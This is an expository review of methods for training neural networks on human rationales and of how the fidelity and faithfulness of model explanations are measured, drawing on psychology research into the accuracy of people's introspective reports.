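# Training Neural Networks to Imitate Human Reasoning: Methods, Measures and Failures

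## What a network can imitate: answers, explanations and reasoning

Training a neural network to imitate human reasoning means giving it some record of how people reach their answers, along with the answers. Ordinary training needs only the answers, such as a doctor's diagnosis for each of thousands of X-rays. The extra record might be the part of the image the doctor looked at, a sentence justifying the diagnosis, or the diagnostic rule the doctor follows. Researchers have tried this with texts, images, legal rules, psychological experiments and language models. The common question is whether a network given people's reasons as well as their answers comes to reason as they do.

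A pupil can write down the right answer, and even the right working, without doing the sum the way the teacher does. Suppose a teacher wants the class to multiply 17 by 24 by splitting 24 into 20 and 4, working out 340 and 68, and adding them to get 408. One pupil copies "408" from a neighbour who used this method. Another copies the neighbour's working as well. A third gets 408 by halving one number and doubling the other (34 × 12, then 68 × 6), then writes out the teacher's method because it earns marks. If they then have to work out 17 × 23 on their own, the first two have nothing to write, and the third gets stuck because 23 does not halve evenly.

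A network can match people in its answers, its explanations, or its computation (the steps that lead from the input to the answer). Cognitive scientists have had terms for part of this distinction for about four decades. *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (Richardson, Varlet and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Zenon Pylyshyn called two systems weakly equivalent when they compute the same input–output function, and strongly equivalent when they also use the same algorithm, built from the same basic operations.

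Pylyshyn's scheme rightly has no separate category for explanations, since a written explanation is another output. A pupil who copies the working has only matched a longer output than one who copies "408". Richardson and colleagues make the same point about the step-by-step text that many language models now produce before answering, which they consider at best a partial and unreliable record of what produced the answer. They also think Pylyshyn's strong standard is too strict, since a brain and a computer have different architectures. For most purposes, it is enough to match the intermediate results. A pupil and a computer program can both compute 340 and 68 on the way to 408, despite their different architectures.

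### How a network learns

A neural network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed nonlinear function. The input is also numbers, such as the brightness of pixels or codes for words, and the last layer gives the answer, often as a probability for each possible label.

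Training sets the weights using a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the right label. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The training procedure calculates which direction of change in each weight would lower the loss. It then moves each weight slightly in that direction and repeats the process over many examples.

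That loss does not measure reasoning, so any pattern that predicts the labels will lower it, including a shortcut, which yields correct answers on the training data without the intended reasoning. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) describes a model for deciding which pneumonia patients need care first. The model learned to predict a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma raises the risk, but the asthmatic patients in the records had better outcomes because hospitals had given them better care.

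A doctor who could read that rule would reject it. But a trained network is usually a black-box model, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot readily read the computation in between. This is true even when the network has learned the right rule. If a person decides by a simple threshold, a network may well learn the threshold from that person's decisions, but *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the network may represent it as a roughly equivalent process that nobody would recognise as a threshold.

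A language model is a network whose basic training task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text. Most of them are transformers, a design that uses what engineers call attention. For each word, the network computes a set of attention weights over the other words in the passage, and these weights fix how much each of them contributes to its processing of that word. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how developers build such a model in stages. Pre-training on huge and varied data comes first, and takes weeks or months. Fine-tuning follows: further training of the already trained model on a narrower set of examples. Developers also train many current models to write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before an answer. (A model that has been through pre-training has already processed a great many human explanations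 before anyone fine-tunes it on new ones, which makes it harder to tell what the new ones taught it.)

### Plausible and faithful explanations

An explanation can be judged on its plausibility and its faithfulness. Plausibility is how closely a model's explanation resembles the one a person would give. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines it slightly differently, as how convincing the explanation is to humans. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation describes the process that produced the answer. The pupil who doubled and halved, then wrote out the teacher's method, gave a plausible but unfaithful explanation. "This patient is at low risk because she has asthma" would have been a faithful explanation of the pneumonia model's prediction, but doctors would have found it implausible.

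An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful, because training can aim at plausibility directly. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a system in which one component makes the decision and another, trained on human explanations, writes the justification. Nothing ensures that the justification reflects how the decision was made. They then imagine a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with its explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind here because, unlike an obviously bad one, it gives the judge no reason to doubt it.

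People cannot tell whether an explanation is faithful just by reading it, because they would need to know how the model works, and then they would not need the explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that researchers therefore use indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do on related inputs. The copied working for 17 × 24 fails this test because it would lead an observer to expect that the pupil can do 17 × 23. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere, and they would rather ask how faithful an explanation is than whether it is faithful.

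A faithful explanation need not describe anything like human reasoning, so the word "fidelity" causes confusion. Here it means how closely a model matches human reasoning, in its answers, its explanations or its computation, but in much of the literature it has nothing to do with people. Researchers often fit a simple, readable model, called a surrogate, to a network's predictions, and *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (2018) uses "fidelity" for how well the surrogate mimics the network. Eshbaugh (2025) stresses in *Faithful to What?* that such a score measures how well the surrogate matches what the network learned, which may differ from the structure of the task. A surrogate with perfect fidelity to the pneumonia model would repeat its mistake about asthma. Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, use the word for a pair of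 tests of whether the marked words are enough for a model's prediction and whether the prediction needs them. Some papers treat it as a synonym for faithfulness.

### What people can record

A rationale is the reason a person gives for an answer, whether as marked evidence, written text or a stated rule. Researchers have trained networks on all three kinds, and on some records that contain less or more information than a rationale.

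- Decisions alone, with no reasons attached. These are cheap. Keswani, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, observe that asking people only for their choices keeps the task simple and so allows very large collections, with millions of judgments in one case.
- Highlights, meaning the words or image regions that a person marks as the ones that mattered. Hartmann and Sonntag (2022), in *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations*, show a pair of sentences, one about a blond child on a couch and the other stating that the child has brown hair. The label is "contradiction" and the highlight is "blond" and "brown".
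- Written explanations. For the same pair, the annotator wrote that a blond child would not have brown hair. Text like this can bring in knowledge that appears nowhere in the input, which a highlight cannot do. Some projects also restrict its form, for instance to a chain of facts leading to the answer. Wiegreffe and Marasović (2021), in *Teach Me to Explain*, found 65 datasets of highlights, free text and these more structured explanations.
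- Spoken thoughts. Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues (2017), in *Rationalization*, had people think aloud while they played the arcade game *Frogger*, and the players then matched their own remarks to their moves.
- Named concepts. A radiologist might note for each X-ray of a knee whether there is a bone spur and how narrow the joint space is, as well as how severe the arthritis is.
- Rules and causal models. A rule might list the conditions under which someone qualifies for a benefit. A causal model is a set of variables with rules for computing each one from others. For the teacher's method it would have a variable for 340, another for 68, and a third for their sum.

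Some records specify much more of the reasoning than others. A highlight shows where to look but not what to do with what is there. A causal model names the intermediate steps, so researchers can look for them inside the network. Ehsan and colleagues used spoken thoughts to train a network that translates a game-playing program's situation and move into a remark a human player might have made. They accept that the remark need not reflect how the program chose its move. They add that people may lack full access to the reasons for their own behaviour, so the human record may itself be wrong.

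### Putting reasons into the loss

Some of these records need no new machinery. Decisions serve as the labels in an ordinary loss, and a language model can learn to produce written explanations with the same next-word loss that it uses for any other text. Highlights usually enter through a second term in the loss:

$$L = L_{\text{answers}} + \lambda \, L_{\text{reasons}}$$

The first term is the usual penalty for wrong answers. The second grows as the network's apparent reasons differ more from the human ones, and λ sets its weight. When λ is zero, the network trains only on answers.

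Suppose a network has to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and the training data happen to contain many negative reviews of films that opened on a Friday. In the review "Friday's film was dreadful", a person marks only the last word, recorded as 0, 0, 0, 1. If the network's importance scores for the four words are 0.6, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, it is relying mainly on "Friday's", and a second loss term that sums the squared differences between the scores and the person's marks equals 1.02. If training shifts the scores to 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.8, the term drops to 0.06.

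The importance scores commonly come from attention weights, which are already in the network, or from the input gradient, which measures how much the output would change if one part of the input changed very slightly. But when a network is very sure of its answer, small changes may hardly move the output, so even relevant parts of the input get tiny gradients. Ross and colleagues therefore penalised large gradients on the parts that people had marked as irrelevant, but did not require large gradients on the relevant parts.

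Ross and colleagues also state that the method assumes explanations faithfully describe how a model behaves, so that pushing them towards human knowledge should push the behaviour there too. But the second term acts on the scores, and if the scores miss part of what the network does, training can make them match the human marks while the network still relies on "Friday's" for its answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) gives this warning. Another problem, according to *Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025), is that the two terms can pull the weights in different directions and leave the network in a poor compromise.

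### Why anyone wants the match

One reason to imitate human answers is to make a model's errors more predictable. In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) point out that societies have had a long time to build safeguards against human mistakes, such as rotating casino dealers and writing on the limb before surgery. Human errors also tend to cluster, so someone who gets calculus wrong will probably admit to not knowing much calculus. The mistakes of early 2025 language models did not cluster this way or come with such admissions. One remedy they suggest is to build models whose mistakes are more like ours, which would mean imitating people's wrong answers as well as their right ones. Predictability matters because people see what a model gets right or wrong, guess from that where else it will succeed, and use it there (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan,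 2024, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*).

Still, a machine can be predictable without being human-like. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) gives the example of a calculator, which people rely on without hesitation because it does what they expect, even though it is superhuman at arithmetic and incapable of language.

Other people want to check a model and correct it. Hartmann and Sonntag describe a form of debugging in which a user spots a fault in a model's explanation and repairs the model by correcting the explanation. The explanation has to be faithful and in terms the user understands, but the model need not reason as the user does. Better behaviour on unfamiliar inputs depends instead on the computation. The pneumonia model would have gone wrong in any hospital that gave asthmatic patients ordinary care, and a computation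 that did not use the shortcut would have prevented this, with or without an explanation.

Some users also want an AI that acts for them to think as they do. Keswani and colleagues argue that some people may trust only this kind of AI to make high-stakes decisions for them. They asked 150 people in the United States to choose among equally accurate hypothetical systems. In 5 of 16 areas, including moral dilemmas, bail and military targeting, a clear majority preferred the system that reasons like a thoughtful person. People were least likely to have a preference about systems for forecasting weather and scheduling meetings.

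Psychologists have the strictest requirement, because they want a network to serve as a model of the mind. Many different algorithms can produce the same behaviour, so a network that predicts people's choices well may do it in a way that no person does. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) places most current AI systems in that category, since their output is like that of natural minds but their internal mechanisms are different. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) calls a close fit to behaviour necessary but not sufficient, and recommends also disrupting parts of the network to see whether its behaviour changes as the psychological theory predicts.

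## How well people's explanations record their reasoning

If people are wrong about how they reach a decision, a network that copies their explanations perfectly will be wrong in the same way. Training on the decisions as well can help, because they sometimes contradict the reasons people give, but the network then has to infer the part of the reasoning that the explanations get wrong from the decisions alone. How much this matters depends on how often people are wrong, which psychologists have debated since the 1970s.

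### Reasons given after a choice

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. In one of their experiments, presented as a consumer survey, interviewers asked 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the one on the far right to the one on the far left by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it could have had an effect when asked directly.

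Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain a choice by judging what would plausibly have caused it, rather than by remembering how they made it. They base this judgment on theories they share with the people around them. For example, a stocking's knit seems a plausible reason for liking it, unlike its place on a table.

If people explain their judgements using general beliefs about what influences people, a stranger who knows only the situation should give the same reasons as the person who made the judgement. Nisbett and Bellows had women read the file of an applicant for a counselling job, varying five facts about her, such as whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. The readers made four judgements about her and reported how each fact had influenced them. Other people, who had not seen the file, guessed at the influences. For intelligence,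 the correlation with the true effects was 0.94 for the readers' reports and 0.98 for the outsiders' guesses, where 1 is perfect agreement. For how much the readers liked her, how sympathetic she seemed and how flexible she seemed, their reports had correlations of −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the outsiders' guesses were about as accurate. The reports and guesses were similar for all four judgements, including those where both were inaccurate.

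But each of these correlations compares only five averages, so they cannot show that any particular reader was wrong about herself. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision*, found a way to detect such errors in individuals. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face, then asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed at once in 46 of 354 switched trials (13%), and in no more than 26% when every later sign of detection was counted.

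Johansson and colleagues called this choice blindness. Some people cited features that only the wrong face had, while others described the face they had really picked (one, shown a woman who was not smiling, praised her smile). Raters who did not know which choices had been switched found the explanations of switched and real choices equally detailed, emotional and confident. Anyone collecting such explanations as training data would struggle to identify the false ones by reading them.

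Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, doubt that people are really blind to the switch. In their first experiment, 41 people chose between photographs on a screen, with 8 switches in 30 trials. They reported 56.4% of the switches at once, and the total rose to 92.1% after the experimenters revealed the trick and asked which pairs it had affected. Their pupils also widened at switches they did not report at the time. According to The Psychologist, Johansson said that interviews after the original study had ruled out a fear of speaking up. Of the ten people in the 2025 experiment who never reported a switch at the time, eight said afterwards that they had given reasons for the picture they had not chosen. Those explanations were false whether or not the speakers knew it, so the dispute matters less for training data than for psychology.

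People did much better in a study by Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between homes to rent, or between films, that differed on nine attributes, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the true weights by fitting models to the choices. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments on homes, and 0.57 for films. Observers who saw the same choices, and earned bonuses for accuracy, guessed the weights less accurately. The participants' reports therefore passed a test proposed by Nisbett and Wilson, which counts a report as self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an outsider's. Participants were less good at saying how they had combined the attributes, and 35% to 47% named the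 right method. The experimenters had also told them in advance to notice how they chose, and the study measured only influences on its list of attributes, which would not have included one like the position of a stocking.

### Thoughts spoken during the task

In the best-known reply to Nisbett and Wilson, *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people can report whatever they are currently attending to, which they identify with the contents of short-term memory. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head will at some point attend to 315, the product of 7 and 45, and can say it aloud. Someone adding 3 and 4 just recalls 7 and has no intermediate step to mention. Thinking aloud means voicing what is already in mind, so Ericsson and Simon expect it to slow people down slightly without changing how they think. But a request for an explanation often calls for information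 that the person never attended to, so they have to infer an answer.

They argued that many of Nisbett and Wilson's questions were of this sort. One experimenter asked people why they had taken more electric shock than average, but no participant could remember making that comparison. The stocking effect, too, appears only in a tally of many people's choices. Ericsson and Simon also complained that the questions usually came too late. Nisbett and Wilson had written that the questions often came within seconds, but people can lose what is in short-term memory in a few seconds if something else takes their attention.

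Reports made during a task have proved much more reliable. In one card-sorting experiment, people put the card where their stated rule said they would on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. The task was simple, and the result shows only that the stated rule agreed with the action. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to and can often describe intermediate results, and neither side of the debate trusts an after-the-fact answer to "why?" A transcript of someone thinking aloud is therefore a better record of reasoning for training data than a justification written after the answer.

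A transcript of someone thinking aloud will still have gaps. Ericsson and Simon list three causes: some steps never reach attention, people stop talking when a task gets hard, and they forget things before they can report them. Practice makes the gaps larger because practised steps become automatic. A transcript is therefore better evidence that someone had a thought than that they didn't.

### From speech to search graphs

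Classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants, because coding the transcripts took so long. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues, 2025) automated the coding. It assigned 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, where players use arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Given 2, 3, 4 and 6, for instance, a player can subtract 2 from 3 to get 1, multiply 4 by 6 to get 24, and multiply the results.

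Speech-recognition software transcribed the recordings. A language model then turned each transcript into a short program that builds a search graph. Each node is a set of numbers still available, and each edge is an operation that the player mentioned. If a player says "three minus two is one", the program adds an edge from {2, 3, 4, 6} to {1, 4, 6}. If a player works backwards, saying that 4 and 6 would work because they multiply to 24, the program records a subgoal as an edge back from 24. An automatic checker looked for faults such as wrong arithmetic and sent faulty graphs back for correction, up to five times.

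Two of the researchers also coded 50 transcripts by hand, and their graphs agreed with each other somewhat better than with the language model's. At their pace, coding the full set would have taken 816 hours. The language model took less than two hours and cost $74.

After exclusions, the analysis covered 541 people and 4,947 attempts. Their searches had a good deal in common, with short sequences of operations recurring far more often than in a random search of the same size. But people differed in which moves they considered. 58% of participants never set a subgoal, and on the problems that require division, 47% of those who failed had never tried dividing. Answers alone would not distinguish someone who never thinks of division from someone who divides the wrong numbers, because both fail to reach 24.

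Thinking aloud may have slightly impaired performance. Players who thought aloud solved 49% of problems, against 53% for a silent control group on the same problems, a difference just short of statistical significance, and they took about seven seconds longer on average. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that the groups reasoned in much the same way. Fox, Ericsson and Best (2011), in *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?*, similarly found no evidence across 94 studies that thinking aloud changes behaviour.

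The recordings also had the gaps that Ericsson and Simon predicted. Of the 6,400, 1,240 contained nothing relevant to the game, even though a voice detector kept prompting quiet players to speak. Coding the transcripts as graphs lost further information, because the graphs could not represent remarks like "There has to be some multiplication here." A language model trained to imitate the raw transcripts would keep such remarks, but it would also learn to omit what the players left unsaid.

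### What speech adds to choices

*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) tested whether spoken thoughts help identify how a person decides. Seventy-two people thought aloud before each of 19 choices between two risky options. For each person, a language model wrote small programs as candidate theories of how that person decided, and the search kept the programs that best predicted ten choices left out of the model's prompt. The researchers ran the search with the other choices alone, and again with the transcripts added.

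Adding the transcripts improved the prediction of the ten left-out choices on average, and for 59.7% of people individually. It also changed the class of the best program for 69.4% of people. Some programs combine the gains, losses and probabilities within each option before comparing the options, some work mainly with the difference between two values, and some apply if-then rules. With the transcripts added, programs that first combine everything within each option replaced 57% of the programs built around a difference.

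People's choices often don't show which procedure they used to decide. If someone takes a sure £50 over an even chance of £90, they may have worked out that the gamble is worth £45 on average, or they may refuse any gamble when a sure gain is on offer. Saying "That's only forty-five" while deciding would suggest that they calculated the average. Speech can also reveal which options a person never considered.

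The 69.4% of people whose class changed is harder to interpret than the better predictions. Xie and colleagues do not report how often the class changes when the same search runs twice on the same data, so some of the changes may be due to chance. The percentages correspond to 50 people whose class changed and 43 whose choices were predicted better, so at least seven people got a different kind of program without better predictions. The search also used the ten left-out choices to select the winning programs, which makes those choices a weaker test than ones it had never used. A transcript could also help predict choices while misdescribing the steps that led to them.

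### False, incomplete, or one of several routes

A person's record of their reasoning can mislead a network by naming causes that played no part, leaving out steps or evidence the person used, or accurately describing only one of several valid routes to the answer. The two-part loss, which has one term for answers and another for reasons, lets us work out how each fault would affect training.

Suppose a network learns to predict the shoppers' stocking choices, with their stated reasons as a second target. Position predicts the choices but never appears in the reasons, so the network can match both only by choosing by position while attributing the choice to the knit in its importance scores or written reasons. More reports of the same kind would not help, because the errors are not random and would not average out. The shoppers share a theory about why anyone prefers a stocking, and the network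 would learn that theory. Its explanations would then seem plausible to readers who also hold it.

If an explanation is incomplete, the network has to fill the gap itself, possibly with a shortcut. Experts may leave the largest gaps, since they are least able to report the steps they have practised most. With highlights, a reason term that treats every unmarked word as irrelevant also trains the network to ignore evidence that people used but did not mark. Researchers can look for such omissions by checking whether a model can reach the answer from the marked words alone.

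When there are several valid ways to reach an answer, text is easier to imitate than numerical targets. A language model trained on examples that work out 17 × 24 both by splitting 24 and by halving and doubling can learn to write either method. But suppose half of the readers of a bad review mark "dreadful" and the other half mark "boring", recorded as (1, 0) and (0, 1). A network that copies one group exactly gets an average squared error of 1. A network that scores both words at 0.5 gets 0.5, so training favours a pattern that no reader produced.

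The same thing can happen with whole methods of deciding. In Morris and colleagues' experiments, only 40% of people weighed all the attributes in the textbook way, and the rest used simplifying rules. A single model of the average participant could misdescribe most of them. More data helps with this problem, though not with false reports, if each record stays linked to the person who made it. Xie and colleagues kept that link by searching for a separate program for each participant.

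## How fidelity to human reasoning is measured

People who agree on an answer can still mark different words as their reasons, so no network can match everyone's markings exactly. Researchers instead measure how close it comes. For answers, they can count how often the network and the person agree. For explanations, plausibility measures compare the words the network marks with the words the person marks, while faithfulness measures test whether the network's answer depends on the words it marked. A network that does well on both probably uses much the same evidence as the person.

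An invented film review shows how the measures work: "We saw it on Friday, and although the costumes are lovely, the plot is slow, muddled and painfully dull." A person labels it negative and marks four words: "slow", "muddled", "painfully" and "dull". A network also labels it negative, and its five highest importance scores fall on "Friday", "plot", "muddled", "painfully" and "dull". Three words are in both sets.

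### Overlap with human marks

Precision is the share of the network's words that the person also marked, here 3 out of 5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of the person's words that the network found, 3 out of 4, or 0.75. Two other scores combine these errors into one number. If H is the set of words the human marked and M is the model's set, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|H \cap M|}{|H| + |M|} = \frac{6}{9} \approx 0.67 \qquad \text{IoU} = \frac{|H \cap M|}{|H \cup M|} = \frac{3}{6} = 0.50$$

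Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of words marked in both highlights divided by the number marked in at least one. For a single pair of highlights, F1 and IoU always rise and fall together.

These scores became standard in language research through *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark, or shared set of tests, built from seven datasets with human highlights. The tasks include judging film reviews, checking facts and reading reports of medical trials. *ERASER* counts a highlight as a match if its IoU with a human one is above 0.5. The network's highlight in the example would fall just short. DeYoung and colleagues consider requiring an exact match too harsh, since one extra word would rule out a match but usually wouldn't change the meaning.

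Overlap scores weight all words equally. The network's two extra words, "Friday" and "plot", lower its score by the same amount, although "plot" is harmless and "Friday" suggests a shortcut. Precision also falls when a network finds good evidence that the person did not mark. People often stop once they have marked enough to justify an answer, so DeYoung and colleagues collected exhaustive marks for parts of some datasets.

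Overlap is somewhat related to what people find convincing. Banerjee, Jha and colleagues (*Lost in Interpretation*, 2026) asked bilingual raters how convincing they found language models' written explanations. The ratings correlated at 0.67 with the F1 between the evidence the models quoted and the evidence people had marked.

### The human agreement ceiling

An F1 of 0.67 means little until we know how well people agree with one another. Their level of agreement is the human agreement ceiling, the highest score a model can be expected to reach. In the ERASER datasets, the average F1 between human highlights ranges from 0.62, for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, to 0.87, for fact-checking. The network in the example would be above the human level on the first task and well below it on the second.

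Researchers who study images often divide a network's agreement with people by a ceiling, which is how well people agree with each other. If many people mark the same photograph, the share who mark each spot gives a human importance map. A rank correlation then compares how the people and the network rank the spots: 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. To get the ceiling, researchers split the people into two random halves and correlate the halves' maps. If the ceiling is 0.66, a network whose correlation with the human map is 0.33 scores 50%. The same calculation works for the words of a review if enough readers mark it.

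The figure of 0.66 comes from Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*. They used maps from an online game in which players marked the parts of a photograph that would help a partner recognise the object. Of the 84 image-recognition networks, the one that best matched people reached 38% of the ceiling, and the most accurate reached only 22%.

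Such percentages need a baseline as well as a ceiling. People tend to mark the middle of a photograph, and Fel and colleagues found that a single average map, used for every picture, did better than about half of the networks. A network could therefore score fairly well by marking the centre. A network could also score above the ceiling, because the average of half the players is noisier than the average of all of them. By the standard formula for such noise, a network that had captured everything the players agree on would correlate at about 0.89 with the full group's map and score 135%.

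Fel and colleagues ran a second test to compare how people and networks use the evidence. They gave 199 people about half a second to decide whether a picture showed an animal, with between 1% and 100% of the important pixels visible. In this test too, the more accurate networks behaved less like people.

### Deleting words to test faithfulness

None of these comparisons shows whether the network used the words it marked. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that tests of faithfulness should leave out human judgement and even the correct labels, because wrong answers need faithful explanations as much as right ones do. They also argue that an explanation can help people work with a model without being faithful. For example, a system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with the highlights than without them,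 though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system decides.

The usual alternative is to delete words and see what happens to the network's confidence. DeYoung and colleagues define two scores, building on earlier work. In both, p is the probability that the network gives to the answer it chose for the full text:

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{rationale alone})$$

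$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(\text{full text}) - p(\text{full text without the rationale})$$

A faithful highlight should have low sufficiency, because the marked words alone should support the answer, and high comprehensiveness, because the answer should suffer without them. (The first name is unfortunate, and some researchers reverse the scale so that high is good.)

Suppose the network gives "negative" a probability of 0.80 for the full review, 0.90 for its five marked words alone and 0.55 for the review without them. Sufficiency is 0.80 − 0.90 = −0.10. The negative value means that the network was more confident without the rest of the review, presumably because the rest included "lovely". Comprehensiveness is 0.80 − 0.55 = 0.25. Without the marked words, the network still gives "negative" a probability above one half, which may be because "slow" remains.

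So sufficiency depends on the unmarked words as much as on the marked ones. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, suggest interpreting the score as the impact of the context. In one of their examples, a model is more confident that a film review is positive when given only the words "the greatest family-oriented" than when given the whole text. They computed sufficiency for human highlights on six datasets with four small transformers. On the whole, the values were positive for BERT and negative for ModernBERT, a newer relative. A good score did not predict that training on the highlights would make a model more accurate.

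Comprehensiveness can miss evidence that the network used. If a review contains both "awful" and "dreadful" and either is enough for a negative label, deleting one barely changes the prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that deletion tests assume each part of the input contributes independently of the others, which is not true of these two words.

The length of a highlight also affects its sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. A highlight that covers the entire text has a perfect sufficiency of zero and the highest comprehensiveness that deletion can produce. Researchers therefore fix how many words to delete. DeYoung and colleagues average over the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words and compare the result with random choices of the same size. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) uses the top 10% to 50% for language models, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied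 Explanations* adjusts the highlights so that every method deletes the same number of words.

Even a perfect result would show only which words the network needs. Someone might average the good and bad points of a film, while a network takes the worst one, and both could depend on exactly the same words. To learn more about the computation, researchers use more specialised measures:

- test sets aimed at one condition of a rule
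- features of the decision process, such as response times
- leakage scores, for information in a concept prediction that goes beyond the concept's meaning
- interchange intervention accuracy, which is how often swapping part of a network's internal state changes its output as a causal model predicts.

### Human highlights under the same tests

Carton and colleagues tested six datasets and four kinds of model in 2020 and found that human highlights, the standard for plausibility, often do not do well in deletion tests. In five of the six datasets, the highlights were less sufficient for RoBERTa, the most accurate model, than for two much simpler methods. RoBERTa's comprehensiveness scores ranged from about 0.3 to 0.5, while those of the simpler methods were far lower. The same highlight can therefore score better or worse depending on the model.

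Some of the poor scores came from incomplete human annotations. In one Wikipedia comment with two personal attacks, the annotator had marked only one, so deleting that one barely changed the model's prediction. In other cases the annotation was adequate and the model was at fault. For a pair of sentences about a man who "sits" on a couch and a man who is "laying" on it, the annotator had marked those two words, which are enough to show the contradiction, but the model's confidence in its answer fell by 0.998 when it was given only those words. A low score alone is not enough to tell which of these problems caused it.

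Scores also varied between classes. When a Wikipedia comment contains no attack, annotators have nothing to mark, so the human highlight is usually empty or nearly empty. The model predicts "no attack" for an empty input, so an empty highlight looks perfectly sufficient and not at all comprehensive.

Carton and colleagues correct for this by measuring the model's output when it gets no text. If the network in the film example gave "negative" a probability of 0.50 for a blank review, deleting every word would lower its confidence by 0.30, and the comprehensiveness of 0.25 would be 83% of that drop. This correction removed most of the difference in comprehensiveness between classes in the fact-checking dataset. Large differences remained for film reviews and a reading-comprehension task, so a model's default answer cannot fully explain them.

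They also trained RoBERTa on the human highlights alone. In four of the six datasets, this model did better on highlights than a model trained on full texts, and in three of those four it also did better on highlights than the full-text model did on full texts. The highlights contained more useful information than the ordinary deletion test could detect, because that test gives fragments to a model trained on full texts.

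### Unnatural inputs

Without its five marked words, the invented review reads: "We saw it on, and although the costumes are lovely, the is slow, and." The network learned from normal sentences, so its confidence may fall because the text is ungrammatical, even if the missing words were unimportant.

*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) describes an extreme case in which a network learns to label single words as positive or negative, and a researcher tests it by replacing the word with a special mask symbol. Every test input is then the same lone mask, which never appeared in training. The network's response to it, and therefore the faithfulness score, depends largely on arbitrary factors such as the network's random starting weights. The problem also arises with real data. *Robust Infidelity*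 (2023) reports that models with the same design and similar accuracy can get very different scores when researchers mask words.

To make text with missing words familiar to the networks, Hase and colleagues added a copy of every training example with the same label and 50% to 95% of its words removed at random. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average and made the networks much more robust to missing words. When they searched at random for the most comprehensive highlights, the best ones scored lower in these networks than in ordinary ones on every dataset, by as much as 0.24. They conclude that the standard faithfulness scores partly reflect how networks react to unfamiliar text.

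The drop may have another cause. A network that has to answer from random fragments may learn to use every available clue, so that no small set of words is essential. In that case, the extra training would have changed both how the network decides and how well the test works.

*Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also trains the model on masked text, and checks that each masked input resembles the training data. It masks the most important words a few at a time and recalculates the importance scores after each round, which helps when words are redundant, like "awful" and "dreadful". An explanation counts as faithful only if masking the words it ranks as important hurts performance more than masking random ones.

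Training of this kind doesn't help someone test an existing network. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) fine-tune a copy of the network on randomly masked inputs, then delete no more of each input than the copy has learned to handle. They checked the method by adding increasing amounts of noise to explanations, so they knew the correct ranking in advance. The method recovered this ranking better than earlier measures for images, text and time series, while plain deletion sometimes ranked random explanations above correct ones. An older method retrained the network on inputs with the supposedly important parts removed, so the network could learn the answer from the pattern of gaps. Random masking avoids this flaw. But Hase and colleagues object to using any separate network for the test, because it may not make decisions the same way as the original.

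Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. Kamp and colleagues got similar scores whether they deleted words or masked them, which suggests that the choice between the two makes little difference. But both methods give the network unnatural text.

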